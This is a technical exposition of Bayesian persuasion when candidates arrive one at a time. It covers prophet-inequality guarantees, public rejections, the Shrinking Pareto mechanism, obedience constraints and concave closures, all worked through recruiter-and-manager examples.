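The best guarantee for a cardinal recruiter is between 19 and 37 percent. If the manager is ordinal, Hahn and colleagues achieve 37 percent. Before the first interview, the recruiter chooses at random whether to apply the classical rule to her own values or to the manager's. She only has to match his chance of picking the best candidate blindly, which is so small when the list is long that she can use her own values nearly every time.

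### Known distributions and a limit on supply

In the second case, the recruiter and the manager both know the distribution that each candidate comes from, and the candidates' values are independent. Hahn, Hoefer and Smorodinsky study this case in *Prophet Inequalities for Bayesian Persuasion* (2020). Prophet inequalities come from a problem about a gambler who sees random prizes one at a time and must take or leave each one. They guarantee him some share of what he would get if he could foresee every prize. Here the prophet is a sender who sees all the candidates before recommending one, and OPT is the best value she can get with persuasive recommendations.

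Suppose the recruiter interviews three people, each equally likely to match any of the eight candidates in the original table. The manager can expect 9 from each person. The convex hull solution is to recommend type 3 half the time and type 5 the other half. The recruiter can't do that, because the expected number of people of each type in three interviews is only 3/8.

The linear programme therefore needs a limit on supply. Let y_j be the probability that the recommended person is of type j, q_j the probability that a given candidate is of type j, and ρ̄ a candidate's average value to the manager.

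```
maximise     y₁ξ₁ + y₂ξ₂ + … + yₘξₘ
subject to   y₁ρ₁ + y₂ρ₂ + … + yₘρₘ ≥ ρ̄
             y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ = 1
             0 ≤ yⱼ ≤ n × qⱼ   for every type j
```

Only the upper limits in the last line are new. With them, she may need more than two types. In the example, she uses the whole supply of types 3 and 5, which makes up 3/4 of her recommendations. She fills the remaining quarter with types 1 and 7, in the ratio 5 to 8, so that the manager's average stays at 9. The programme's value is 8.44. No rule can do better, even one that knows all future options in advance, because the programme leaves out some of the conditions that a persuasive rule must meet.

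She turns the solution into signals by saying HIRE for each type with probability equal to the fraction of its supply that the solution uses. Types 3 and 5 always get a HIRE, type 7 gets one about 41 percent of the time, and type 1 about 26 percent. In the last round, she says HIRE whatever the type. This is Dughmi and Xu's scheme of HIGH and LOW marks. Hahn and colleagues observe that it also works for sequential arrivals, because no mark depends on later files.

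Each round produces a HIRE with probability 1/n, so the chance of at least one in n rounds is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is always above 1 − 1/e, so the guarantee of about 63 percent still holds. In the example, she gets 7.13 on average. She recommends someone 5 times in 9, and that person is worth 8.44 on average. Otherwise the manager takes the last person, worth 5.5.

When the recommender and the decision-maker have the same interests, the recommender faces the same problem as the gambler, who cannot guarantee more than about 74.5 percent when the distributions are identical. The best guarantee for persuasion with identical distributions is therefore between 63 and 74.5 percent.

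### The best rule, worked out from the last round

For a particular problem, she can do better than the general scheme. Hahn and colleagues compute the best rule by starting from the last interview, where she recommends anyone, and working backwards. In each earlier round, she knows what waiting is worth to her and to the manager, and she decides whom to recommend by solving a small linear programme with two conditions. After HIRE, the manager must not prefer the later candidate with the best average, and after NOT, he must not prefer the person in front of him to waiting.

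With three interviews, the result is as follows.

| Interview | Always HIRE | Sometimes HIRE | Recruiter's expected value before the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5, 7 | 1 (five times in eight) | 7.29 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 6 (three times in four) | 6.70 |
| 3 | everyone | | 5.5 |

In the first interview, waiting is worth 9 to the manager and 6.70 to the recruiter. The recruiter's rule is a straight line through the point (9, 6.70) with a slope of about −0.16. She recommends every type above the line and randomises over type 1, which lies on it. In the second interview, the line goes through (9, 5.5) and has a slope of −1/8. Type 6 now lies on the line. She would rather wait than have a type 6 candidate hired, but she recommends them to make up for recommending type 1, who is good for her and very poor for the manager.

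Dughmi and Xu's two stocks show that an adviser sometimes loses nothing when options arrive one at a time. The adviser says "buy" to the first stock if it is moderate and otherwise tells the investor to wait for the second. The investor complies, because after a "wait" the first stock is worth 1 to him on average and the second is worth 1 + ε/3. He ends up with a moderate stock whenever there is one, so the adviser gets the same 5/9 as when she can see both stocks at once.

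This computation takes n − 1 linear programmes, even if the candidates' distributions all differ. That case is #P-hard for a sender who sees all the candidates at once. However, a sender who sees them one at a time may get a far lower payoff.

### When no share is certain

If the distributions differ, there may be no guarantee at all. Hahn and colleagues prove this with two candidates. The first is always worth 1 to the manager and nothing to the recruiter. The second is equally likely to be worth 2 − ε to the manager and 1 to the recruiter, or nothing to either, where ε is a small positive number.

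A recruiter who could see both candidates would recommend the second whenever that candidate was good and the first otherwise. The manager would always get the better candidate, so he would comply, and the recruiter would get 1/2.

When candidates arrive one at a time, the recruiter has nothing to tell the employer at the first interview, because he already knows the first candidate's value and she doesn't yet know the second's. If he waits, he can expect 1 − ε/2, which is less than the first candidate's value, so he hires the first and the recruiter gets 0. She can't promise him better advice later, because by the second interview only one candidate is left and no signal would change his decision. Since OPT is 1/2, no positive share of it can be guaranteed in general.

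The same thing happens whenever a late candidate has a low average value but a tiny chance of being excellent for both the recruiter and the manager. A recruiter with foresight could tell the manager when waiting was worth it, but if the recruiter lacks foresight, the manager settles for a safer early candidate.

### A standing option that restores the guarantee

Now suppose the manager also has a current employee whom he can keep at any time, worth 1 to him and nothing to the recruiter. He is then willing to let the first candidate go. At the second interview, the recruiter says HIRE only if the candidate is good, and otherwise he keeps the employee. Having this option makes her advice useful to him, and she gets 1/2, as much as with foresight.

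Hahn and colleagues call this condition a satisfactory status quo. The standing option must be worth a fixed amount ρ_E that is at least as high as every candidate's average. (It is equivalent to assume that the last candidate has the highest average.) The manager's best alternative to her advice is then always the same, so one threshold serves for every round. If x_ij is the probability that she recommends candidate i and that this person is of type j, the programme becomes

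```
maximise     Σ xᵢⱼ ξᵢⱼ
subject to   Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ρᵢⱼ ≥ ρ_E × Σⱼ xᵢⱼ   for every candidate i
             Σ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1
             0 ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ qᵢⱼ
```

Each candidate now has a separate condition, because the manager knows which round it is and must be willing to follow a HIRE recommendation in every round.

If the sender simply followed this solution, she might fill the post early and miss later candidates. To avoid this, she randomly decides in each round whether to consider the candidate at all, so that each candidate's overall chance of being considered is exactly 1/2. If r_i is the chance that the post is still open in round i, she considers the candidate with probability 1/(2r_i) if it is open. This probability never exceeds 1, because she hires a candidate of type j in round i with probability x_ij/2 and the x_ij add up to at most 1, so the post is still open at least half the time. When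 she considers a candidate of type j, she says HIRE with probability x_ij/q_ij.

She then gets half of the programme's value, which is at least half of OPT. By the programme's first condition, a candidate with a HIRE is worth at least ρ_E to the manager. A candidate with a NOT is worth at most ρ_E, because the candidate's overall average is no higher than that. Waiting is worth at least ρ_E, because the manager can always fall back on his employee.

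No rule can guarantee the recruiter more than half of what she would get with foresight. Suppose the standing option and the first candidate are each worth 1 to the manager, and the first candidate is also worth 1 to the recruiter. The second candidate is worth 10 to both people with probability 1/10 and nothing otherwise. With foresight, the recruiter gets 1.9 on average. Without it, she gets 1 on average whether she recommends the first candidate or waits. If the second candidate is instead worth K with probability 1/K, her average with foresight approaches 2 as K grows, while she still gets 1 without it. The drawn lots would give her 0.95 when K is 10. Her interests and the manager's are identical in this example, so the loss is entirely due to not seeing the future.

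The model assumes that both people know what the standing option is worth. In *Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption for a single seller whose customer privately knows the value of an uncertain alternative. They compute an advertisement that is as close to optimal as the seller likes.

The guarantee improves as the number of posts grows. If the manager wants to hire k people and has k standing options, Hahn and colleagues guarantee the sender a share of 1 − 1/√(k + 3). This is 1/2 for one post, 2/3 for six and 9/10 for 97. When there are many posts, one early hire uses only a small part of the capacity, so she can consider each candidate more often.

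The recruiter is guaranteed the same share with several managers if she signals to each one privately, where k is now the smallest number of posts any manager has. She sends at most one HIRE per candidate, so two managers never act on the same advice. If she must announce her signals to everyone, several managers may want the same person, and in some problems she again has no guaranteed share, even though every manager has a good standing option.

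### Changing who informs and who commits

Later work has mostly changed the roles in the problem while keeping these constants. *Intrinsic Robustness of Prophet Inequality to Strategic Reward Signaling* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removes the recruiter. Each candidate chooses what to disclose to the manager and wants only to be picked. The manager announces a threshold and takes the first candidate whose expected value, given the disclosure, reaches it.

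A candidate whose average value already meets the threshold reveals nothing. Any other candidate reveals only whether the value is above a cutoff, which the candidate sets so that values above it average exactly the threshold. For example, if a candidate's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 7, the best cutoff is 4, because values between 4 and 10 average 7. The candidate passes 60 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent under full disclosure.

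When candidates are honest, a manager who sets his threshold at half the expected value of the best candidate gets at least half of what a prophet would. Tang and colleagues prove that when candidates are strategic, the same threshold guarantees him (1 − 1/e)/2 of the prophet's value, or about 32 percent. If the strategic candidates have identical distributions, a suitable threshold guarantees him half. These guarantees concern the manager's value, whereas Hahn and colleagues' concern the recruiter's.

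In *Delegated online search*, Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2024) give the power to commit to the manager. He does not see the candidates, but he announces in advance which proposals he will accept. The agent sees the candidates and decides whom to propose, so he may pass over people who are good for the manager in the hope of finding someone better for himself. In the worst case, the manager gets only a share of order 1/n of what he could get by searching himself, where n is the number of candidates. The loss is much smaller when the two people's interests are close. If their values for any option never differ by more than a factor β, the manager gets a share of at least order 1/log β.

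Two other papers consider costly searches. In *Information Design of a Delegated Search*, one party pays for each search, the other evaluates the finds, and they split the final payoff in fixed proportions. The evaluator's best policy is a series of acceptance standards without lotteries, and the searcher stops once the current find meets the standard. Because the split is fixed, both parties prefer better finds and disagree only about how long to keep looking, so the policy doesn't have to balance a candidate like 3 against a candidate like 5.

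*Persuaded Search* (Mekonnen, Murra-Anton and Pakzad-Hurson, 2023) models an adviser who charges for information about each good and has only limited power to commit. High future prices would discourage the customer from searching further, which limits what the adviser can charge. In equilibrium, the customer stops at the socially efficient point, and the adviser collects the whole gain from the search. The adviser persuades the customer not to settle for marginal goods, since a longer search brings in more fees. If the customer can also get some information free from another source, the search may become inefficient.

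## Resetting the threshold when the receiver sees rejected options

The rules for candidates who arrive one at a time work only if the manager never learns the values of the candidates he rejects, but in practice he often does. Hahn and colleagues point out that a rejected candidate goes on the market, which can make all the relevant information public, and that the same happens to investments that a leading private equity fund passes over. The manager then knows exactly who is left after each rejection, so his threshold changes from round to round.

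The threshold moves because the candidates form a fixed pool. If each candidate's values were drawn independently, as in Hahn and colleagues' work on prophet inequalities, the manager would learn nothing about the next candidate from seeing a rejected one.

### How the threshold moves

Suppose the recruiter and the manager both know the eight value pairs, the candidates come in random order, and the manager turns down the first. He then sees which candidate he rejected, and his new threshold is the average of his values for the other seven.

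| First to leave | New threshold | Best lottery over the other seven | Recruiter's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.14 | 3 and 5 | 8.62 |
| 2 | 9.86 | 3 and 5 | 8.71 |
| 3 | 9.43 | always 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 9.29 | 3 and 5 | 8.90 |
| 5 | 8.57 | 3 and 7 | 8.71 |
| 6 | 8.43 | 3 and 5 | 9.19 |
| 7 | 8.29 | 3 and 5 | 9.24 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 and 5 | 9.33 |

The last column gives what she could get if no later rejection became public. If candidate 8 leaves first, the manager has lost his best prospect, so she can recommend candidate 3 two-thirds of the time. If candidate 2 leaves first, he has lost a poor prospect, so she can recommend candidate 3 only about 36 percent of the time.

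The eight new thresholds average 9, the same as the old one, so a manager who got no advice would expect 9 whenever he chose to stop and would gain nothing from seeing the rejected candidates. Seeing them matters only because it changes which recommendations a manager will accept.

The original coin toss between candidates 3 and 5 no longer works. If candidate 2 leaves first, a HIRE is still worth 9 to the manager, but the other six people average 10, so he refuses it. If candidate 5 leaves first, the manager can work out that the coin selected candidate 3, who is worth 6 to him, so he refuses that recommendation too.

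### Solving the problem backwards

Hahn and colleagues again compute the best rule backwards from the last interview, but they now need a solution for every set of candidates who might remain. They compute each solution from the solutions for sets with one fewer candidate.

Let C be the set of remaining candidates, m its size, and U(C) the recruiter's best expected value from that point on. The unknown xᵢ is the probability that she says HIRE if candidate i is in the room, and ρ̄₋ᵢ is the average ρ of the others in C.

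```
maximise     (1/m) × Σ [xᵢ ξᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) U(C without i)]
subject to   Σ xᵢ (ρᵢ − ρ̄₋ᵢ) ≥ 0
             0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1
```

The constraint makes the manager willing to follow a HIRE recommendation. If he refuses one, the recruiter stops advising him, and he can expect only the average value of the other candidates.

A NOT needs no constraint of its own, because the averaging argument from the fixed set applies again in each round.

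Suppose five candidates have left and only 2, 3 and 5 remain. The recruiter first solves the three possible pairs.

| Pair left | Recruiter's value | Manager's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 and 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 and 5 | 9 | 9 |

In the first two pairs, both people prefer the same candidate. They disagree about candidates 3 and 5, and the constraint requires her to say HIRE for candidate 5 at least as often as for candidate 3, so she can do no better than choose at random.

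Now she can solve the set of three. With candidate 3 in the room, she gets 10 from a HIRE and 8 from waiting. With candidate 5, she gets 8 from a HIRE and 10 from waiting. She would like to recommend only candidate 3, but candidate 3 is worth 1.5 less to the manager than the average of the other two, while candidate 5 is worth 7.5 more than the average of the others. She therefore always recommends candidate 3 and recommends candidate 5 one time in five. Her expected value is 9.53, compared with 9.67 if he could not see the rejected candidates. The manager gets 7.4 instead of 7.

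Each programme is easy to solve. It has a single constraint besides the limits on the probabilities, so she never needs to randomise over more than one candidate in a round. But there are 2ⁿ programmes for n candidates, which means 256 for eight candidates and more than a billion for thirty. Hahn and colleagues leave open whether a faster exact method exists.

### The Shrinking Pareto mechanism

For longer lists, Hahn and colleagues propose a rule that solves only one small problem in each round.

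1. When a candidate comes in, run the Pareto procedure on everyone who has not yet been rejected, including this person. The threshold is their average ρ.
2. Draw one of them from the resulting lottery.
3. If the draw selects the person in the room, say HIRE and stop. Otherwise say NOT, cross this person off the list and repeat with the next.

This mechanism runs the procedure on the people who can still be hired, rather than on those who have already arrived, as the Growing Pareto mechanism does.

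The rule is persuasive because every round is a fixed-set problem of the original kind, with a lottery that gives the manager at least the average of the remaining people. The recruiter must draw again in each round. If candidate 5 leaves first, the manager can infer that she drew candidate 3 in that round. But she then draws between candidates 3 and 7, with odds of 19 to 9, and he knows nothing about the result.

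With candidates 2, 3 and 5 left, the mechanism draws candidate 3 with probability 5/6 and candidate 5 with probability 1/6. The recruiter gets 9.44, slightly less than the optimum of 9.53. The optimal rule keeps the five-to-one ratio but raises both probabilities until candidate 3 always gets a HIRE. The manager still complies, because multiplying every xᵢ by the same number does not affect whether the constraint holds.

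### What the mechanism guarantees

OPT is still the recruiter's best value when rejections stay secret. Public rejections cannot give her more than OPT, since the manager can always ignore her and get the average of the full list.

Let a and b be the two candidates in the first round's lottery. With probability 1/n, the draw selects the first candidate to arrive, and this gives her OPT on average. Otherwise she continues with one candidate fewer. The proof counts her value as zero if the missing candidate is a or b. For any other missing candidate, it uses the result from the previous section that losing one random candidate reduces the value by a share of at most 3/n.

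Suppose she can secure a share g of the best value in every problem with n − 1 candidates. With n candidates she then gets at least

```
(1/n + g × (n − 3)/n) × OPT
```

If g is 1/3, this is OPT/3. With three candidates or fewer, the first round alone is worth at least OPT/3, so the guarantee of 1/3 holds for lists of any length. Hahn and colleagues expand the same sum round by round and get 1/3 for long lists. Their theorem gives 1/2, but its proof and their table of results both give 1/3.

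An ordinal sender loses a share of only about 2/n with each missing candidate, so (n − 2)/n replaces (n − 3)/n in the same calculation. Substituting g = 1/2 then gives 1/2 again. The paper's exact bound is 1/2 − 1/(2n).

### Why no rule can secure more than half

Hahn and colleagues construct a list on which even the best rule gets little more than one half, which shows that a guarantee above one half is impossible. Here is the list with ten candidates.

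| Candidates | Worth to the manager (ρ) | Worth to the recruiter (ξ) |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's favourite | 8/9 | 1 |
| One worthless candidate | 0 | 0 |
| Eight good candidates | 1 | 0 |

The average ρ is exactly 8/9. If rejections stay secret, the favourite just meets the threshold, so the recruiter recommends this person every time and gets 1.

If rejections are public, she gets 1 only when the favourite arrives before the worthless candidate. If the worthless candidate comes first, she has to pass this person over, and the remaining nine people average 80/81. The favourite is now below the threshold, and the formula for α gives a probability of only 1/9.

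The threshold rises by only a tenth, but the frontier between the favourite and the good candidates is very steep. The good candidates are only slightly better for the manager than the favourite, so the recruiter must recommend a good candidate many times to make up for recommending the favourite once.

The worthless candidate kept the threshold low, which works only while the manager thinks he might still end up with that candidate. In general, the sender's best value on such a list is 1/2 + 1/n, which is 0.6 with ten candidates and 0.51 with a hundred. Her values are all 0 or 1, so the limit applies to both ordinal and cardinal senders. The Shrinking Pareto mechanism is therefore about as good as possible for an ordinal sender. For a cardinal sender, the best guarantee is between 1/3 and 1/2.

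### When the sender does not know who is coming

So far the recruiter has known the whole list. Suppose instead that she learns each candidate's values only when that candidate arrives, while rejections are still public. Hahn and colleagues again require a rule that would persuade even a manager who knows the list, and they prove that no such rule can guarantee more than 2/n of OPT.

The proof uses two lists that she cannot tell apart at first.

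| Type of candidate | Value pair (ρ, ξ) | Number on list I | Number on list II |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the recruiter's favourite | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B, the manager's favourite on list I | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| C, everyone else | (1/2, 0) | n − 2 | n − 1 |

On list I the average ρ is 1/2. If the recruiter knew the list and rejections were secret, she would toss a coin between A and B, so OPT is 1/2.

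Now suppose she has seen only Cs. The manager knows which list it is, and each list limits what she can do.

- **List II.** The only people left are A and some Cs. By refusing A, the manager would gain 1/2 on average. By refusing a C, he would lose a little, because he might end up with A. These gains and losses balance only if she says HIRE to a C at least as often as to A.
- **List I.** B is also still to come. The gains and losses from refusing a C cancel out, and she must say HIRE to B at least as often as to A.

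She has to satisfy both conditions because she doesn't know which list it is. If B has already been rejected, she knows that it is list I, but the manager also knows that only A and Cs are left, so the condition for list II applies again. So in every round she must be at least as willing to recommend anyone else as to recommend A.

This limits A's chances to those of a random pick. Suppose m people are left, including A, and she says HIRE to A with probability p. Anyone else in the room gets a HIRE with probability at least p. If no later rule can give A more than a 1/(m − 1) chance, then A's overall chance is at most

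```
(1/m) × p + ((m − 1)/m) × (1 − p) × 1/(m − 1) = 1/m
```

whatever p is. Working back from the last round, A's chance from the start is at most 1/n, which is a share 2/n of the OPT of 1/2. With a hundred candidates, that is 2 percent. She can always secure at least 1/n of OPT by recommending someone at random.

Either difficulty alone would hurt the recruiter less. If she knew she had list I, she could say HIRE to whichever of A and B came first and get the full 1/2 despite the public rejections. If she did not know the list but rejections were secret, the Growing Pareto mechanism would give her about a quarter of OPT. Once she had seen B, she could recommend A half the time, and the manager would accept because the candidate might be B.

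The recruiter can run a lottery between A and B only if she knows that B exists and the manager thinks the person in the room may be B. She doesn't know that B exists until B arrives, and once B has left, the manager knows that the person in the room isn't B.

The result depends on the manager knowing more than the recruiter. If the manager were as unsure as the recruiter about which list it was, he would follow a first-round rule that recommended B every time, A slightly more than half the time, and never a C.

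### A manager who wants only his favourite

Public rejections hurt the recruiter much less if the manager is ordinal, and not at all if she also knows the list. With the eight candidates, she always says HIRE for candidate 3, and in round t she says it for candidate 8 with probability 1/(8 − t). Candidate 3 gets the job with probability 7/8, the same as when rejections are secret. Once candidate 8 is rejected, the manager has lost the only candidate he was hoping for, so he is willing to take anyone. A cardinal manager, by contrast, becomes harder to satisfy after seeing a poor candidate rejected.

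If the recruiter doesn't know the list, public rejections reduce her guaranteed chance of placing her favourite from about 37 to 25 percent. As soon as she passes over someone who is the best so far for the manager, he learns that she is applying the classical secretary rule to her own values rather than his, which he couldn't tell if rejections were secret, and he may then ignore her.

Hahn and colleagues' solution treats both people's interests equally. The sender watches half the candidates and then recommends the first one who is the best so far for either her or the receiver. If she watches a share c of a long list, her favourite gets the job with probability at least c(1 − c), which is highest at c = 1/2. Hahn and colleagues prove that no persuasive rule does better when the two people's rankings are exactly opposed.

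### Knowledge that the sender cannot see

When a rejection is public, the recruiter knows exactly what the manager has seen. The effects are different if the manager learns something privately. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2011) studies a school that designs its grades to get students hired. One student in five is good, and an employer hires a student who is at least as likely to be good as bad. The employer sees the grade and interviews the student. With probability p, the interview correctly shows whether the student is good.

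If the interview is uninformative (p = 1/2), the school can get 40 percent of its students hired. As interviews become more accurate, this share falls to 28 percent at p ≈ 0.71, then rises to 32 percent at p = 0.8. Below 0.71, the school designs a top grade that convinces even an employer whose interview went badly. Above 0.71, it awards top grades more freely, but they convince only an employer whose interview went well, so a more accurate interview helps the school. The employer's gain from the arrangement drops to zero at p ≈ 0.71. Kolotilin notes that this reversal cannot happen if the interview result is public.

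A sender may not know how good the receiver's private source is. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, consider a sales platform whose customers also read a review site that the platform cannot see. The platform can learn what it needs by varying its own signals and watching whether customers buy. Its average loss per customer, compared with a platform that knows how the site works, falls roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of customers, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many customers.

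## Testing whether one threshold is enough

The Pareto procedure requires only that the manager get his threshold on average, which is enough when he cannot tell the files apart beforehand. If he can tell them apart, a rule can meet the threshold on average and still include a recommendation he would refuse.

### Three candidates the manager already knows

Suppose three people have applied for a post, and the manager knows all of them. A is an engineer, B is a salesman and C is a generalist. The manager thinks the work is equally likely to be mostly technical or mostly sales. The recruiter knows which it will be. She earns 1 if he hires B and nothing otherwise.

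| Worth to the manager | Technical work | Sales work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without advice the manager hires A, so his threshold is 4.5. If the work is sales, the recruiter recommends B, who is also his best choice. If it is technical, she recommends B with probability x and A otherwise. His average payoff is then (4 + 9(1 − x))/2, which is at least 4.5 if x is at most 4/9. At x = 4/9 she expects him to hire B in 13 cases out of 18, which would be worth 0.72 to her.

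The next table gives each candidate's value to him after each message, under this rule and under a more cautious one with x = 1/3.

| Rule | Message | Frequency | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4/9 | "take A" | 5/18 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| x = 4/9 | "take B" | 13/18 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 3 |
| x = 1/3 | "take A" | 1/3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| x = 1/3 | "take B" | 2/3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

Under the first rule, he hires C whenever he hears "take B", and the recruiter gets nothing.

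Her mistake was to let a gain on one recommendation offset a loss on another. Following the first rule gives the manager 4.5 on average, 1.5 more than always hiring C. That 1.5 is a gain of 1.67 from the cases where she says A minus a loss of 0.17 from the cases where she says B. But he can do better by hiring A when she says A and C when she says B, which gives him 4.67.

The recruiter therefore has to check the inequalities of Dughmi and Xu one by one. They are called obedience constraints, and there is one for each recommended option and each alternative to it, so six in this example. Let b₁ and b₂ be the probabilities that she recommends B for technical and for sales work. The two constraints on "take B" are

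```
against A:   4b₂ ≥ 9b₁
against C:   4b₂ ≥ 3b₁ + 3b₂,   which means b₂ ≥ 3b₁
```

The constraint against C is stricter. Since b₂ is at most 1, b₁ is at most 1/3, so she gets at most (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3. The rule with x = 1/3 achieves this. The manager then gets 5 on average, half a point above his threshold, and she can't use that half point to increase her own payoff.

The single threshold is still useful as a first step. Every rule that the manager follows must meet it, so the best value under the threshold alone is an upper bound on what the recruiter can get. She can compute the rule that gives this value, work out what he would believe after each recommendation, and check whether he would prefer any alternative to the recommended option. If he never would, the rule is optimal. Otherwise, she has to solve the full linear programme.

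The result of the test depends on C, whom she never recommends. If C were worth 2.5 to the manager in either kind of work, the rule with x = 4/9 would pass the test. If C were worth 3.9, the single-threshold calculation would still give 0.72, but she could get only 0.51.

### The hull over beliefs

Kamenica and Gentzkow give a construction that works without symmetry. It also uses a convex hull, but the horizontal axis shows the receiver's belief instead of his expected value.

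In the example, let p be the probability the manager assigns to sales work. He hires A if p is below 2/3, C if p is between 2/3 and 3/4, and B if p is at least 3/4. The graph of the recruiter's payoff against p stays at 0 until p = 3/4, then jumps to 1.

The beliefs that her messages produce need only average to the prior of 1/2, so her possible payoffs are the heights at which the vertical line at p = 1/2 passes through the convex hull of the graph. The best payoff lies on the hull's upper edge, called the concave closure, which is the smallest concave function on or above the graph. Here it rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (3/4, 1), so its height at the prior is 2/3. The beliefs she has to produce are the p-coordinates of the line's two ends, 0 and 3/4. After "take A" he is certain that the work is technical, and after "take B" he thinks it is sales with probability 3/4.

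The picture also shows where the single threshold goes wrong. Without C, the manager would switch from A to B at p = 9/13, where the two are worth the same to him. The line from (0, 0) to (9/13, 1) has height 13/18 at the prior, or about 0.72, which is what the recruiter expected.

In the prosecutor example, the horizontal axis is the judge's probability μ that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so the concave closure is 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 above that. At the prior of 0.3 it equals 0.6, the 60 percent conviction rate. The sloped part of the closure runs from a belief of 0 to a belief of 0.5, and the prior is three-fifths of the way along, so the judge must reach the belief 0.5 in 60 percent of cases.

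Kamenica and Gentzkow turn such beliefs back into a rule with one formula. The probability of sending a message in a given state is the belief in that state after the message, times the message's overall frequency, divided by the state's prior probability. A guilty defendant gets the message "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.3 = 1, and an innocent one with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7. If the prior were 0.5 or more, the graph and its closure would coincide at that point, and the prosecutor would gain nothing from an investigation.

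The best investigation has two features, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that these hold in general, except for some coincidental payoffs. First, when the judge takes the action the prosecutor likes least, she is certain that it is right. If she acquitted any guilty defendants, he could move them to the group she convicts and get more convictions. Second, when she is uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions. Otherwise, he could add a few more innocent defendants to the group she convicts.

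With n states, a belief has n − 1 independent coordinates, so one can draw this picture only for two or three states. Replacing the belief with a single number, such as the expected state, simplifies the plot but gives only an upper bound on the sender's value. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, the state is −1, 0 or 1, the receiver picks a number as close to it as he can, and the sender gets the square of his number. (They let him choose only between 0 and 1, but the example needs the range from −1 to 1.) Her payoff, plotted against the expected state, has a concave closure of 1 everywhere. But she gets 1 only when he is sure that the state is −1 or sure that it is 1, which cannot happen every time if the state is sometimes 0. With three equally likely states, she does best by revealing the state, which gives her 2/3 on average. The simpler plot still shows correctly whether she can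 gain from persuasion.

### Yes-or-no decisions

One threshold is always enough when the receiver has only two options. Suppose the manager can accept or refuse a single applicant, and refusing is worth 0 to both people. He follows the advice if he doesn't prefer to refuse after "accept" or to accept after "refuse". If he would refuse without advice, accepting is worth less than 0 to him on average. A rule that makes accepting worth at least 0 after "accept" therefore makes it worth less than 0 after "refuse", so he follows both messages. If he would accept without advice, the same argument works with the two messages swapped.

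The recruiter can then find her best rule by sorting. Suppose the applicant is equally likely to be any of four types.

| Type | Worth to the manager | Worth to the recruiter | Her gain per unit of his loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 1 | no loss |
| X | −4 | 8 | 2 |
| Y | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | −8 | 4 | 0.5 |

1. Recommend every type that is good for both people. This is only W, who gives the manager a surplus of 5.
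2. Sort the types that are good for her and bad for him by her gain per unit of his loss.
3. Go down the list, recommending each type in full while the surplus lasts.
4. Randomise over the type at which the surplus runs out.

Type X uses up 4 units of the surplus. The last unit covers half of type Y, so she recommends Y half the time and never recommends Z. Her average payoff is (1 + 8 + 1)/4 = 2.5. If she had started with Y, which uses the least surplus, she could have recommended X only three-quarters of the time, and her average payoff would have been 2.25. If the types were not equally likely, she would multiply each type's values by its probability before allocating the surplus, which leaves the ratios unchanged.

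*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) also treats this as a knapsack problem, but it sorts the states by the receiver's value alone. This order is correct when the sender gains the same amount from every "yes", as the prosecutor does from every conviction. The best rule then reveals only whether the state is above or below a cutoff, with a lottery at the cutoff if necessary.

The sorting rule again uses a common exchange rate, λ, which is 1 in the example. Each type scores ξ + λρ, and the recruiter says "accept" when the score is positive. She can randomise on type Y because it scores exactly 0. The same rule covers types that are good for the manager but bad for her. She recommends them if their scores are positive, because the manager's gain from them offsets the losses from other types she recommends.

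### How many messages the sender needs

Bare recommendations are enough in the standard problem, so the sender needs at most one message for each of the receiver's options. She also needs no more messages than there are states. If her messages produce more beliefs than that, she can drop one and reweight the rest without changing the average belief or lowering her payoff, by the same argument that reduced her lotteries to two options. Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues (2025), in *The Extreme Points of Fusions*, describe the beliefs that remain as affinely independent, which means that any change in their weights would change their average. With n states, at most n beliefs can be affinely independent.

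With infinitely many states, the best rule may need infinitely many messages. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a product with two qualities, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender's payoff is the customer's estimate of x₁ times his estimate of x₂. Since x₁x₂ equals ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, she wants him to know the sum of the qualities but not their difference. Announcing the sum gives her 7/24, or about 0.29, while revealing both qualities or revealing nothing gives her 0.25.

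The sender may also need more messages if she has to meet an extra condition on average, which *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi, 2020) calls an ex ante constraint. One of the paper's motivating cases is an adviser who has to keep briefings to a busy executive short on average.

To see how a constraint adds a message, suppose demand is equally likely to rise or fall. The executive expands the firm only if he is sure that demand will rise, cuts back only if he is sure that it will fall, and otherwise does nothing. The adviser earns 1 if the executive expands or cuts back. We measure how much a briefing reveals by the squared distance between 1/2 and the executive's updated belief that demand will rise. Full honesty scores 1/4, and the constraint caps the average at 1/8.

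The adviser's best rule is to tell the truth half the time and say nothing otherwise. This takes three messages ("rise", "fall" and silence) and earns her 1/2 on average. With two messages, her best rule is to say "fall" one time in three, and only when it is true. The other message leaves the executive 75 percent sure of a rise, so he does nothing, and she earns 1/3 on average.

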